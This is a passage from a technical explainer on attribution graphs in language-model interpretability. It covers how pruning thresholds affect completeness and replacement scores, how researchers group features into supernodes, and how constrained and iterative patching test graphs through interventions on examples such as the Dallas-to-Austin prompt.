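The completeness scores are almost equal, but the CLT's replacement score is far higher. Path length probably explains most of the gap. Raising each completeness score to the power of the average path length in the capital-city comparison (2.3 and 3.7 steps) gives about 0.60 for the CLT and 0.40 for the PLTs, close to the measured replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. The calculation is rough because the path lengths come from a different prompt, but it suggests that PLT graphs lose about as much at each step as CLT graphs and have more steps.

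The replacement score is an uncertain guide to which design describes the model better, because a shortcut like the one Lange and colleagues found in CLTs raises the score and makes the explanation worse. Neither score involves a test on the original model.

A replacement model can match the original model's output more closely and still get a lower replacement score. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues describe an attempt to train GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

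### Scores after pruning

Once the program has pruned a graph, the scores treat the deleted nodes as errors. *The Circuits Research Landscape* gives the recipe for the replacement score. When the program removes a feature, it adds the feature's outgoing effects to the error node at the same layer and token position, and then computes the score as usual. In the worked example, where there were no errors to begin with, the scores fall as follows if F2 and F3 are in different layers:

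| Features kept | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| F1, F2, F3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F1, F2 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.66 | 0.45 |

The condition about layers matters because the program adds the effects before it takes absolute values. If F2 and F3 were in the same layer at the same position, their effects on the output, 3 and −1, would merge into a single error of 2. The pruned graph would get a better score only because the two effects it left out partly cancel.

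One can also score the much smaller subgraph that a person has pinned. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, did this for the published Dallas subgraph on Neuronpedia, counting only the features that the person had selected as explained. Its 21 features gave a completeness of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. A subgraph of 458 features selected and grouped by a program reached 0.83 and 0.53. So the hand-made explanation accounts for less than a third of the influence from the prompt to the answer, although it has the correct intermediate step and is much easier to read.

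A score of 0.30 does not mean that the explanation is 70% wrong, because the missing parts may be necessary but "boring", such as features for "this is a math problem" in a graph about addition. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their own subgraphs because they often leave out such parts. This is a fair reason, but it also means that readers cannot tell how much of the missing influence was boring and how much the researchers did not understand.

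### One graph at four thresholds

Ameisen and colleagues published four versions of the graph for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". The four versions differ only in their pruning threshold.

| Threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Reducing the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.04. Reducing it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes but lowers completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. The first cuts have little effect per node because they remove a long tail of very weak nodes. By the time the graph is small enough to take in at a glance, each further cut removes nodes that contribute substantially to completeness.

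The table shows no obvious cutoff. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds of 80% for nodes and 98% for edges "arbitrary", and explain that they picked the values by hand to keep important paths while making the graphs small enough to interpret. At the default, 30% of the influence-weighted input in this graph comes from errors or from nodes that the program deleted.

### Settings in later work

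The arbitrary defaults have become something of a standard. The documentation for Hanna and colleagues' library lists 0.8 and 0.98, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses the same pair. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which tries to predict from attribution graphs whether a language model's code is correct, also uses 0.8 for nodes. Its inputs to the prediction include counts of the nodes left after pruning, so changing the threshold changes the data even though no person reads the graphs.

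People who want to read or label graphs often prune harder. The links published by Hanna and colleagues set the viewer's filter to 0.6 for the Dallas graph and 0.7 for a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used 0.7 for one experiment and 0.4 for two others. Its method uses a language model to label every feature, which cost about $0.60 per graph at 0.7 and about $0.05 at 0.4.

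The same threshold can give graphs of very different sizes. A threshold of 0.7 left 27 nodes in the acronym graph but about 585 features per graph for Patel and colleagues, who used Gemma-2 2B with PLTs. The models, transcoders and prompts all differ, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Graph sizes for the Dallas prompt vary just as widely on a single model. Patel and colleagues had 42 features at 0.4, while Birardi and Paulo started from 1,182 with a CLT and a looser threshold. The threshold alone therefore gives readers little idea of how much was pruned. Reporting the number of nodes and the completeness score would be more useful.

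*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a different rule, dropping every edge whose weight is below a fixed size. This is simpler, but the result doesn't depend on where the edge leads. In the worked example, F3's edges to F1 and to the output both have size 1, so a fixed cut-off keeps both or removes both. The influence-based rule gives them scores of 0.15 and 0.10, because the scores also depend on how much the target matters and how much other input it receives.

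In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) adapted the method to FLUX.1, an image generator. They kept the 80% and 98% thresholds but applied them separately to the model's text and image parts. The text features were mostly in early layers, and the image features dominated later ones. Mazur et al. argue that a single ranking can delete whole regions that take part in the computation, because everything in those regions falls just below the common threshold. Language models may have the same problem with early layers or certain token positions, though *DifFRACT* does not test this.

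In the image graphs, the size after pruning also depends strongly on how evenly influence is spread. Graphs that explained a text feature were smaller than those that explained an image feature before pruning (a median of 4,092 nodes against 10,356) but larger afterward (493 against 310). Influence was spread more evenly across text features, so it took more of them to reach 80%.

Mazur and colleagues never prune error nodes. They reason that if the program deleted error nodes silently, readers could not tell a gap in the transcoder from structure that pruning had removed. *CodeCircuit* instead uses graphs that keep only the most influential nodes, and it counts the error nodes that remain. Such a graph can have few error nodes either because the transcoder worked well or because the errors were numerous but each too small to survive pruning.

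The edges into a feature should add up to its pre-activation, apart from constant terms, so Mazur and colleagues could also measure the loss with signs included. Pruning accounted for about 5% of the total on average over 86 graphs. This is reassuring, but it is not comparable with a completeness score, because the check covers only the edges that lead directly into the feature being explained, and deleted edges with opposite signs cancel. On some graphs pruning brought the sum closer to the correct value, which the researchers attributed to cancellation rather than a better explanation.

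### Sparser transcoders or harder pruning?

Researchers can get a small graph either by pruning or by training the transcoder with a stronger sparsity penalty. *The Circuits Research Landscape*, by Lindsey and colleagues, reports a comparison of the two methods. The researchers trained CLTs for GPT-2 with the same design but different levels of sparsity, pruned their graphs at different thresholds, and compared the replacement scores of graphs that ended up equally sparse.

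Using both training and pruning to limit the number of active features gave better scores than relying on training alone or relying too much on pruning. The researchers estimate that a transcoder should have about 5 to 10 times as many active features per token as the final graph needs. For a final graph with 20 features per token, that means training a transcoder to have about 100 to 200.

A likely reason is that the training penalty has to work for all kinds of text, while pruning takes account of the prompt. A transcoder limited to 20 features per token has to use them to reconstruct everything the MLPs do, including much that doesn't affect the next word. A less sparse one can represent more of the computation, and pruning then keeps the part that matters for this output. Some pruning gives a better graph than none at the same size, which suggests that pruning is more than a convenience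 for the viewer.

### Could the threshold change the story?

The main step survives pruning in the worked example, but that graph has only three features. The best evidence from real graphs comes from Patel and colleagues, who tested 100 prompts that need an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They pruned at a threshold of 0.4, which leaves only 40 to 80 nodes, and looked for features that represent the intermediate state or country. A language model found and grouped such features in 97 graphs. The researchers checked the other three by hand and found the features in two. On simple prompts like these, the main step almost always survives even heavy pruning.

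They also varied how many features they gave the language model in 15 other graphs, which they had pruned at 0.7. With the 50 most influential features, the model made an average of 7.1 groups per graph. With all of them, about 585, it made 8.3. The number of features in groups rose much more, from 27 to 208, so the extra features mostly made existing groups larger and added few new ones.

This result is weaker than it looks because the method was likely to give a stable number of groups whether or not the weaker features contained something new. Under its instructions, the language model forms groups from the top 50 features, then places each later feature in an existing group or leaves it ungrouped. It may create a new group only when a relevant concept is clearly absent, which the instructions describe as rare. A final step merges and drops groups, and without it the average was 11.1.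 About two-thirds of the features in the full graphs were left ungrouped.

Work on FLUX.1 suggests something similar. Mazur and colleagues tripled the number of features whose inputs the program traced, from 500 to 1,500 per graph. The pruned graphs grew from 317 to 652 nodes but matched the results of interventions only slightly better.

Pruning therefore probably keeps the main route to an answer across a fairly wide range of thresholds, at least when one route dominates. It is more likely to remove secondary routes and opposing effects, because they consist of weaker nodes and edges. A claim that a model used only one route, or that nothing opposed the answer, needs a much looser threshold than a claim that a certain step was present.

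None of these studies compared people's explanations of the same graph at two thresholds, which would be the most direct test. Users can try a version of this test themselves by generating the graph with a loose threshold, building an explanation with the viewer's filter hiding weaker nodes, and then relaxing the filter to see whether any of the nodes that appear would change the explanation.

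## How do people group features into supernodes?

Even a pruned graph usually contains several features that mean almost the same thing. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer research model completes with "DAG", Ameisen and colleagues found three features active on the word "Digital". The features respond to different capitalisations of the word and in different contexts. Those differences may matter on other prompts, but here the only relevant fact about the word is that it starts with a D, and all three features had positive edges to the same later nodes. The researchers therefore merged them into one supernode.

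Grouping simplifies the diagram without changing the computed graph. In the acronym diagram, the "Digital" group feeds a group called "say D_", whose features promote a D as the first letter, and the path continues to "say DAG" and the output. Groups of very different sizes each appear as a single box. For example, "say D_" contains six features and "say _A" contains one.

### Choosing the groups

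Birardi describes the usual routine in a blog post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*. The user traces back from the output, reads the features' example texts, groups the features that seem to play similar roles, and revises the groups by trial and error. Birardi spent several days annotating the Dallas graph by hand before he looked for a faster way.

Ameisen and colleagues list several kinds of similarity that can justify a group:

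- The features are active in similar contexts, like the three "Digital" features.
- The features have similar links to the vocabulary, because the same tokens activate them directly or because they raise the logits of the same tokens. The "say D_" features fit this description.
- The features have similar edges, so they receive input from the same nodes or send output to the same nodes.

These criteria can conflict, and researchers use whichever one suits the claim they are making about the mechanism. For example, Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The important features are all about numbers, so a single "numbers" group would satisfy the first criterion. But the researchers wanted to show that the model computes the sum's last digit and its approximate size along separate paths, so they had to keep features for "ends in 6" apart from features for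 "about 30".

They also generally want the nodes in a group to promote each other and to affect later nodes with the same sign. They don't explain these preferences at length, but an invented example shows why both are sensible. Suppose a group contains two features, P and Q. An earlier group feeds only P, and only Q feeds the answer. The diagram has one arrow into the group and one out, so a reader will naturally conclude that the earlier group helps produce the answer. But in the full graph, the path through this group exists only if P also feeds Q.

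The signs matter because an arrow combines the effects of the whole group. If P supports the answer with a weight of 0.3 and Q opposes it with a weight of −0.3, the weights add up to zero and the arrow disappears, even though both features affect the answer.

A feature can belong to a group even if most of what it responds to has nothing to do with the group's label. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues formed one group from features sensitive to "Michael", a layer-1 feature for the pair "Michael Jordan", features for other celebrities, and some polysemantic features, including one that is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". They included it because it shares a facet relevant to the prompt. This is reasonable for explaining one answer, but the supernode's label then describes what its features contribute on that prompt and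 may describe them poorly in general.

Birardi gives a similar example from the Dallas graph. Neuronpedia's automatic label for feature 12928 of layer 1 was "AssemblyCulture". His own program, which measures how features respond to short test prompts about related concepts, labelled it "(texas) related". The feature activates most strongly on a Texas government document that contains both "Texas" and "Austin". One document is weak evidence for either label, but a user who relied on the automatic label would probably have left this feature out of a "Texas" group.

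Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features according to their decoder vectors or their edges in the graph, but no automated method could produce the full range of groups they needed. This is probably because a clustering program applies one measure of similarity throughout, while the researchers varied theirs depending on the claim. Language models can be more flexible, and Patel and colleagues have since reported automatically generated groups that score as well as human ones on automated measures of interpretability.

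*Circuit Tracing* calls supernodes a "not-very-principled abstraction". It does not measure how coherent its groups are, and leaves readers to judge that from the features. For the case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues settled the labels and groups before they measured the results of any interventions, so they could not move features between groups to make an experiment look better.

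### The groups in a published Dallas graph

The subgraph that Hanna and colleagues published for the Dallas prompt, made with Gemma-2 2B, shows what such choices look like in practice. It has five groups and three ungrouped features:

| Group | Active on the word | Layers of its features |
|---|---|---|
| capital | "capital" | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 |
| state | "state" | 0, 6 |
| Texas | "Dallas" | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 |
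| preposition followed by place name | "is" | 18, 19 |
| capital cities / say a capital city | "is" | 7, 16, 17, 21 |
| (no group) | "is" | 18, 20, 23 |

In the resulting explanation, the word "Dallas" activates features for Texas, the word "capital" activates features for capitals, and at the last word the model combines the two and promotes "Austin".

The nodes in each group all come from one token position, but their layers can be far apart. For example, the "Texas" group runs from layer 4 to layer 20 of a 26-layer model. This group has the most members and matters most for the claim that the model identifies the state before it names the capital.

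### Other ways to group the same nodes

Another careful reader could have divided these nodes differently in at least four places.

Hanna and colleagues put feature 15589 of layer 20 in the "Texas" group at "Dallas" but left it on its own at "is". Grouping by similar contexts would put the two nodes together, since they are the same feature with the same example texts. But their edges may not be similar enough to group them, because information can move from "Dallas" to "is" only through attention. The node at "Dallas" can therefore affect the output only through an attention head, while the node at "is" can affect it directly.

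Keeping the nodes apart lets the diagram show information about Texas moving to the end of the prompt. Merging them hides that movement inside a single box, but gives the reader a fuller picture of how much the Texas features contribute to the answer.

Hanna and colleagues made the opposite choice in another graph in the same paper. On the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", a layer-21 feature was active on both "Jordan" and "al", and they put both nodes in the "basketball" group. They also put a layer-15 feature's nodes at "juega" and "al" together in the "play" group. Either convention is defensible, but readers comparing the two diagrams need to know that the "Texas" group covers one word of its prompt and the "basketball" group covers two.

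**Dallas and Texas.** In their diagram for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues drew an arrow from a "Dallas" group to a separate "Texas" group. The Gemma diagram includes the word "Dallas" but no group of Dallas features. A reader who expected one might check the layer 4 and layer 7 features in the "Texas" group, since features in early layers often respond to specific words. If those two turned out to be mainly about the city, the reader could move them to a new group, which would add a step to the explanation.

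A program can also put the two in one group. *ADAG* (2026), a paper on describing attribution graphs automatically, reports a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" for a version of this question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The program also produced many weak clusters about other states and their capitals, which hardly affected the answer. The groupings come from three different models, so some of the variation may be due to the models themselves.

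The name "capital cities / say a capital city" covers both features that represent the idea of a capital city and features that prepare the model to write the name of one. Patel and colleagues instructed their language model to keep concept features separate from "say X" features, and to keep features that suppress a word separate from both. Under that rule, the four features would probably form two groups. The layer-21 feature promotes the names of cities, so it would go with "say a capital city". The layer-7 feature might represent the concept, because "say X" features are more common in late layers.

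Under the instructions from Patel and colleagues, grammatical patterns also stay ungrouped unless they are central to the prompt. The group "preposition followed by place name" would probably not be made under this rule. Its name is slightly odd anyway, because the features are active on "is", which is not a preposition. They may respond mostly to phrases such as "in Paris" in other texts, where the shared facet is that a place name comes next.

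All of these alternatives keep Texas as an intermediate step, but they differ in how many steps lead up to it, whether the diagram shows information moving between words, and how clearly it separates features that represent capitals from features that lead the model to name one. The choice of grouping also affects later experiments, since researchers often change a whole group at once. When Hanna and colleagues tested the Texas step, they weakened the Texas features at "Dallas" but not at "is".

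### How edges between supernodes work

In the simplified diagram, one arrow replaces all the edges between two groups. Ameisen and colleagues compute its weight as a weighted average:

edge(S → T) = Σ f(n)·I(n) / Σ f(n)

Both sums run over the nodes n in the target group T. I(n) is the total input that node n receives from the source group S, and f(n) is the share of n's input that comes from outside T.

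Here is an example with two target nodes:

| Target node | Share of input from outside the group | Input from the source group | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Sum | 1.4 | | 0.54 |

The edge weight is 0.54 / 1.4 = 0.39. A plain mean of the two inputs would be 0.30. The weighted figure is closer to the first node's input because that node gets all of its input from outside the group, while the second gets 60% of its input from within the group.

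The weighting is useful when a group contains features that repeat one another. Suppose a "Texas" group starts with one feature that gets all its input from "Dallas". Inputs are written as shares, so the arrow from "Dallas" has a weight of 1. The user then adds a second feature, which gets all its input from the first. A plain mean would fall to 0.5, as if the group depended less on "Dallas". The second feature's external share is zero, so it doesn't count in the weighted average, and the arrow keeps its weight of 1.

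The formula averages over the target group but adds up the contributions of the source group, so an arrow can become stronger because the user adds more features to its source. Suppose the six features in "Texas" have direct edges to "Austin" that total 0.10, and the ungrouped Texas feature at "is" has a direct edge of 0.15 to "Austin" (the numbers are again invented). Adding that feature to the group would raise the weight of the arrow from "Texas" to "Austin" from 0.10 to 0.25, even though the model hadn't changed.

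If the user splits the source group "Texas" into an early and a late group, its arrow to "Austin" becomes two thinner ones. The edges between the early and late features, which used to be inside the box, now appear as an arrow between the two groups. A thin arrow may therefore represent a weak effect, or part of a stronger one that the user has divided among several boxes.

Grouping can also create loops, which the full graph never has. At the word "is" in the Dallas graph, the "capital cities" group has features in layers 7, 16, 17 and 21, and the "preposition" group has features in layers 18 and 19. The layer-17 feature can affect both preposition features, which can both affect the layer-21 feature. The diagram could then have arrows in both directions between the two groups, and a reader couldn't tell which group acts first. Putting the layer-21 feature in a separate "say a capital city"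 group would remove the loop.

The formula returns a number for any set of nodes, whether or not the group makes sense. It does so even for the invented group of P and Q, where the arrows suggest a path that doesn't exist. The user can check a group by opening it and following the edges between individual features.

### Why are there so many similar features?

One reason is feature splitting, where a transcoder learns several narrow features instead of the one general feature a person would expect. A true "say 'during'" feature, for example, would be active on every prompt that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve such prompts and found no feature that was active on all of them.

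*Circuit Tracing* repeated the test with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) of five sizes, from 300,000 to 30 million features. In its chart, the most general feature was active on six of the twelve prompts and came from the smallest CLT. In the largest CLT, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt. So the larger a CLT is, the more features a person may have to group to recover a simple idea such as "say 'during'".

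The narrow features may still be meaningful. "During" can introduce a period of history, a medical procedure or a football match, and the model may process these contexts differently. The test covers only one word and twelve prompts, so it gives little evidence of how much splitting varies across concepts. But the increase in splitting with transcoder size is a problem for the method, because researchers want large transcoders to reproduce more of the model's computation. A smaller transcoder would give a simpler graph but larger errors.

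Splitting also makes graphs hard to compare. A user who traces two of the "during" prompts might draw a "say 'during'" supernode in each, and the two supernodes could have the same name and the same place in the diagram without sharing a single feature. Ameisen and colleagues note that it is hard to study whether a mechanism generalises across prompts when different features in a category are active each time.

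A related problem is feature absorption, in which a general feature is inactive in some cases that fit it because a more specific feature represents them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. On a prompt about New York, that feature would be inactive and a New York feature would be active instead. A user who wanted a "US cities" supernode would have to know to include the New York feature.

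One suggested improvement is a hierarchical dictionary, which would contain both general and specific features and let researchers choose the level they need. Proposals include "Matryoshka" sparse autoencoders, which nest a small set of features inside larger ones, and methods that combine related features after training. Until such a method works well for transcoders, people have to choose the level by hand when they group features.

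Similar features also arise from repetition across layers. In many models, the residual stream grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer. Normalisation divides the stream by its overall size, so an old signal fades as the stream grows. For example, a signal of size 1 makes up a tenth of a stream of size 10 but a hundredth of a stream of size 100. The model has to amplify the signal repeatedly to keep it readable.

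This is how the seven-step chain of Copenhagen features arose in the graph made with per-layer transcoders (PLTs). Merging such a chain into one supernode seems to improve the graph, and is close to what a CLT does automatically, but it can hide details that matter. In the PLT graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, which started a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other. If this also happens in the original model, two boxes labelled "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" with one arrow between them would leave out the feedback.

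Some features may look similar only because people have not examined them closely enough. Addition is a good test because Ameisen and colleagues could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. They had earlier labelled features from ordinary example texts and made many mistakes. For example, they thought a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" was one for "the sum ends in 5". The two would look much alike in the example texts, because the answer ends in 5 in both cases.

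The distinction matters because these features belong to different steps. The first recognises a particular pair of final digits, and the second collects the results of several such pairs, including 7 and 8. Ameisen and colleagues show that a network of this kind cannot go straight from the two numbers to a general feature for their sum. Before the threshold, a feature's input is just a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, apart from a constant. It follows that

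input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active on both pairs on the left. But if both are above the threshold, at least one pair on the right must be too, so the feature would also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model needs an intermediate step to avoid this error. Putting both kinds of feature in one "sum ends in 5" group would hide that step, even though every feature in the group would seem to fit the label.

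Most prompts don't allow such a complete check, because nobody can list every possible harmful request or every name a model might not recognise. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that when they study prompts in ordinary language, they are combining features with different roles into broad groups such as "unknown entity" and "harmful request".

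## What do intervention checks show?

Researchers can test a finished supernode diagram with interventions, in which they change features in the running model and check whether the expected effect follows. If Gemma-2 2B uses Texas features to get from "Dallas" to "Austin", weakening those features should make "Austin" less likely, and replacing them with California features should produce "Sacramento".

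The check is necessary because the graph describes the local replacement model, whose outputs match the original's whether or not the two work in the same way. A low transcoder reconstruction error doesn't show that they work in the same way either. In one experiment in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), transcoders trained without one part of the usual objective still reproduced the model's internal states very closely. But the model's predictions moved further from the original's when these transcoders replaced real layers, especially the final ones.

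Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that interventions reduce the dependence on the transcoder but don't remove it. The researcher changes the transcoder's features, but the original model produces the answer. If the transcoder misrepresented the original computation, the effects that the graph predicts would tend not to appear. Some dependence remains because the researcher can change only what the transcoder has features for.

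### Constrained patching

To change a feature, a program changes what the feature adds to the MLP outputs. Suppose a feature has activation a on the prompt and the researcher wants to multiply it by M. At each layer that the feature writes to, the new MLP output is

y′ = y + (M − 1)·a·d

where y is the MLP output from the normal run and d is the feature's decoder vector for that layer. With M = 0 the feature's contribution disappears, with M = −1 it changes sign, and with M = 10 it becomes ten times as large. The rest of y stays as it was, including the part that the transcoder failed to reconstruct.

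A feature from a per-layer transcoder (PLT) writes to one layer, so one such calculation is enough. A feature from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) writes to many layers, and the features in a supernode often start at different depths, so the researcher has to choose a range of layers. Ameisen and colleagues call their main method constrained patching. It works as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
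2. Use the formula to compute new MLP outputs for every layer in the range.
3. Run the model again with the MLP outputs in the range fixed at these new values.
4. Let the MLPs after the range respond freely, but keep the attention patterns from the first run.
5. Compare the new logits and feature activations with the normal ones.

No MLP inside the range can respond to the change. Suppose weakening a "Texas" feature should also weaken an "Austin" feature. If both features write only inside the range, the "Austin" feature's contribution to the MLP outputs stays the same. Such knock-on effects can appear only after the range ends.

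### Why not change every layer as the model runs?

Adding or subtracting the feature's decoder vector at each layer while the model runs would be simpler, but with a CLT it can count the same effect twice.

Suppose a feature writes 2 units of a "Texas" signal to the MLP output at layer 2 and another 2 units at layer 3, and that in the original model, layer 3 produces its 2 units by copying what layer 2 wrote. Removing the feature should lower the total signal from 4 to 0. But if the program subtracts 2 units at layer 2 while the model runs, layer 3 has nothing to copy, so its output falls to 0. The program then subtracts 2 units at layer 3 as well, which takes that output to −2. The total has fallen by 6 instead of 4, and the excess can become large over many layers.

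Constrained patching avoids this because the program computes both outputs before the second run starts. It sets the outputs of layers 2 and 3 to their recorded values minus 2, so layer 3 can't make the adjustment again.

However, the choice of range affects the result. Ending the range too early leaves out much of what the feature writes to later layers, while ending it too late leaves few MLPs to respond. Ameisen and colleagues say this makes it hard to measure a feature's entire effect in one experiment.

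### Iterative patching

Iterative patching lets effects spread inside the range. After changing a feature, the program recomputes the features that read from the next layer, applies their new values, and repeats this up to the end of the range. It then puts the resulting residual stream back into the original model. Weakening a "Texas" feature can therefore weaken an "Austin" feature two layers later, even if both are in the range.

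Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph, partly because iterative patching repeatedly encodes and decodes the signal, so errors accumulate. Iterative patching is also circular, because it uses the transcoder to compute the knock-on effects inside the range, and the transcoder's account of the model is what the check is meant to test. It shows more fully what a change does in the replacement model, but it is less likely to reveal where the original model behaves differently.

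The library by Hanna and colleagues uses iterative patching by default, but it also offers constrained patching and a mode for direct effects only. The same features and strengths can give different results in different modes, so people who report an intervention from the library should say which mode they used.

### Interventions on the acronym graph

On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", Ameisen and colleagues suppressed one supernode at a time by reversing the sign of all its features (a strength of −1). Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its first letter. The "say DA_" supernode weakened when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as expected if it combines the two.

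Intervening on the group "say _A" at a strength of −1 had only a minor effect on the answer, but at −5 the effect was visible. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the weak result to the group having a single feature and affecting the answer indirectly, through "say DA_". Both reasons are plausible, but someone who had tried only −1 might have concluded that the group did not matter. A report that a group has an effect is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the intervention strength.

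Researchers can also use the graph to predict where in the model a change should work. The "Analytics" features mostly act through later groups in layer 13 and beyond, so Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of suppressing them to level off if the range of layers they intervened on ended just before layer 13, and to shrink if it ended later. The shrinkage comes from the method, because a range that covers all the later groups also stops them from responding. They ran this experiment with strong suppression to locate the important layers.

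Interventions on a prompt about Michael Jordan tested whether two routes in the graph were separate. One route starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while the other starts from Jordan's name and promotes basketball. Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group greatly reduced the logit for "basketball" but affected the other group much less. The smaller effect on the other group makes the result more informative than the drop in the logit alone, because it is consistent with the routes running in parallel.

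### Interventions on the Dallas graph

Researchers have tested the Texas step in at least two models:

| Experiment | Model | Change | Answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppress "Dallas" | Other state capitals |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppress "say a capital" | Words that are not capitals |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento |
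| Lin | Gemma-2 2B | Suppress "capital" | Texas |
| Lin | Gemma-2 2B | Suppress "Texas" | Albany |
| Hanna and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B | Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento |

In the last experiment, Hanna and colleagues found the California features by tracing the same question about Oakland. They multiplied the Texas features at the word "Dallas" by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original values. These were presumably the values on the Oakland prompt, since multiplying a feature that was off on the Dallas prompt would leave it at zero. They used constrained patching over layers 16 to 21, a range late enough for all the changed features to have an effect.

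Before the swap, "Austin" had a probability of 44.1%. Afterwards the top answer was "Sacramento" at 30.3%, followed by "San" at 11.2% and "Austin" at 8.7%. "San" could begin the name of several Californian cities, but also of San Antonio, Texas. The swap made the right capital the top answer, but the model was less certain than before and still gave "Austin" some probability.

Replacing a group is a harder test than suppressing one, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from outputting "Austin" but few would make it output "Sacramento". Albany fits the explanation because it is also a state capital. However, nothing in the diagram specifies New York, so the result confirms only that the model still favored a capital after it lost the state.

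In Lin's other test, the model answered "Texas" without the "capital" step. This suggests that the information about Texas does not depend on the capital, and that the Texas group is more than a set of features that prepare the model to say "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues also replaced "Texas" with places that are not US states. Some of these swaps worked, but only with a larger injection. The researchers suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into the mechanism the prompt activated.

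Hanna and colleagues gave the model a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan and multiplied the Spanish features by −2, both in the prompt and in the text the model generated, at every position except the marker that begins the text. The model's continuation changed from "baloncesto en la NBA" to "basket for the Boston Celtics". The language changed but the subject stayed the same, as expected from the separate groups for "basketball" and "Spanish".

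### Which effects are nearly guaranteed?

Some agreement between a graph and an intervention follows from the arithmetic. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting feature B. If a researcher suppresses A, B will almost certainly weaken, because the transcoder computes B's activation from the residual stream, and A's decoder vector affects that activation through the same fixed operations that the program used to compute the edge. Ameisen and colleagues say the agreement is guaranteed if the intervention's layer range ends at B's layer.

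If C lies after the range, it provides a real test, because it will weaken only if the original model's MLPs turn the changed signal into the output that the transcoder attributes to B. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the knock-on effects on features like C and on the answer as the informative part of the experiment.

Lindsey and colleagues describe two reasons why effects after the intervention's layer range can differ from the graph. Mechanisms that the graph missed may overwhelm a direct effect, or an indirect effect may not exist in the original model. In the Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "Say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. The graph has a direct link from "Dallas" to "Texas", so depending on the layers, the drop in "Texas" may have been almost automatic. The drop in "Say Austin" and the change in the answer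 are stronger evidence about the model.

Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output, which are easy to interpret and free of these artifacts. This seems right, but an intervention can also change the output directly, without acting through later layers. In the Gemma experiment, the range ended at layer 21 and the model's last layer is 25, so only four MLPs could respond. Only one of the features pinned in the published Dallas subgraph, in layer 23, lies beyond the range. The California features may have led the model to "Sacramento" through the remaining layers, or they may have raised the logit for "Sacramento" more or less directly. The new answer alone is not enough to determine which happened.

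The swap also starts in the middle of the supposed chain, so it shows that features for a state can determine which capital the model names, but not that the model normally derives the state from the word "Dallas". Suppressing "Dallas" tests that step, but the most direct measurement, the drop in "Texas", is least informative there.

A successful intervention also does not prove that the label is right. Šekrst and Geld make this point about experiments that change text descriptions of a model's internal state. Such an experiment can show that a state is causally connected to a choice without showing whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards a certain output. Similarly, features that lead to "Sacramento" could represent California, its government, or a wider set of associations with California. Asking more varied questions while the same features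 are active, such as one about the state's largest city, would narrow this down.

### Strengths and layers chosen by trial

Setting features to zero is often too weak to change an answer. Ameisen and colleagues often had to use negative multiples to suppress a group of features, and values well above a feature's typical activation to add a group. They call their choice of strengths "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". Without intervention, a transcoder feature's activation is never negative, so a strength of −4 gives the feature a value it would not have on any prompt.

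Their explanation is that an intervention captures only part of the mechanism, even if the features do what the graph suggests. Part of the signal may be in the error nodes, for example, or in similar features outside the group. In the Gemma experiment, Hanna and colleagues didn't change the Texas feature at the word "is", so they may have had to push the Texas features at "Dallas" harder to compensate. This explanation is reasonable, but a strong push could also work for reasons unrelated to the graph.

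Lindsey and colleagues show how a result can depend on the strength of an intervention. They used features from an English prompt to change a request for an antonym into a request for a synonym in English, French and Chinese. They set the features to six times their activation on that prompt, but the synonym overtook the antonym at about four times in each language. The similar crossover points support their claim that the three languages share a mechanism, although four times is far above the features' ordinary level.

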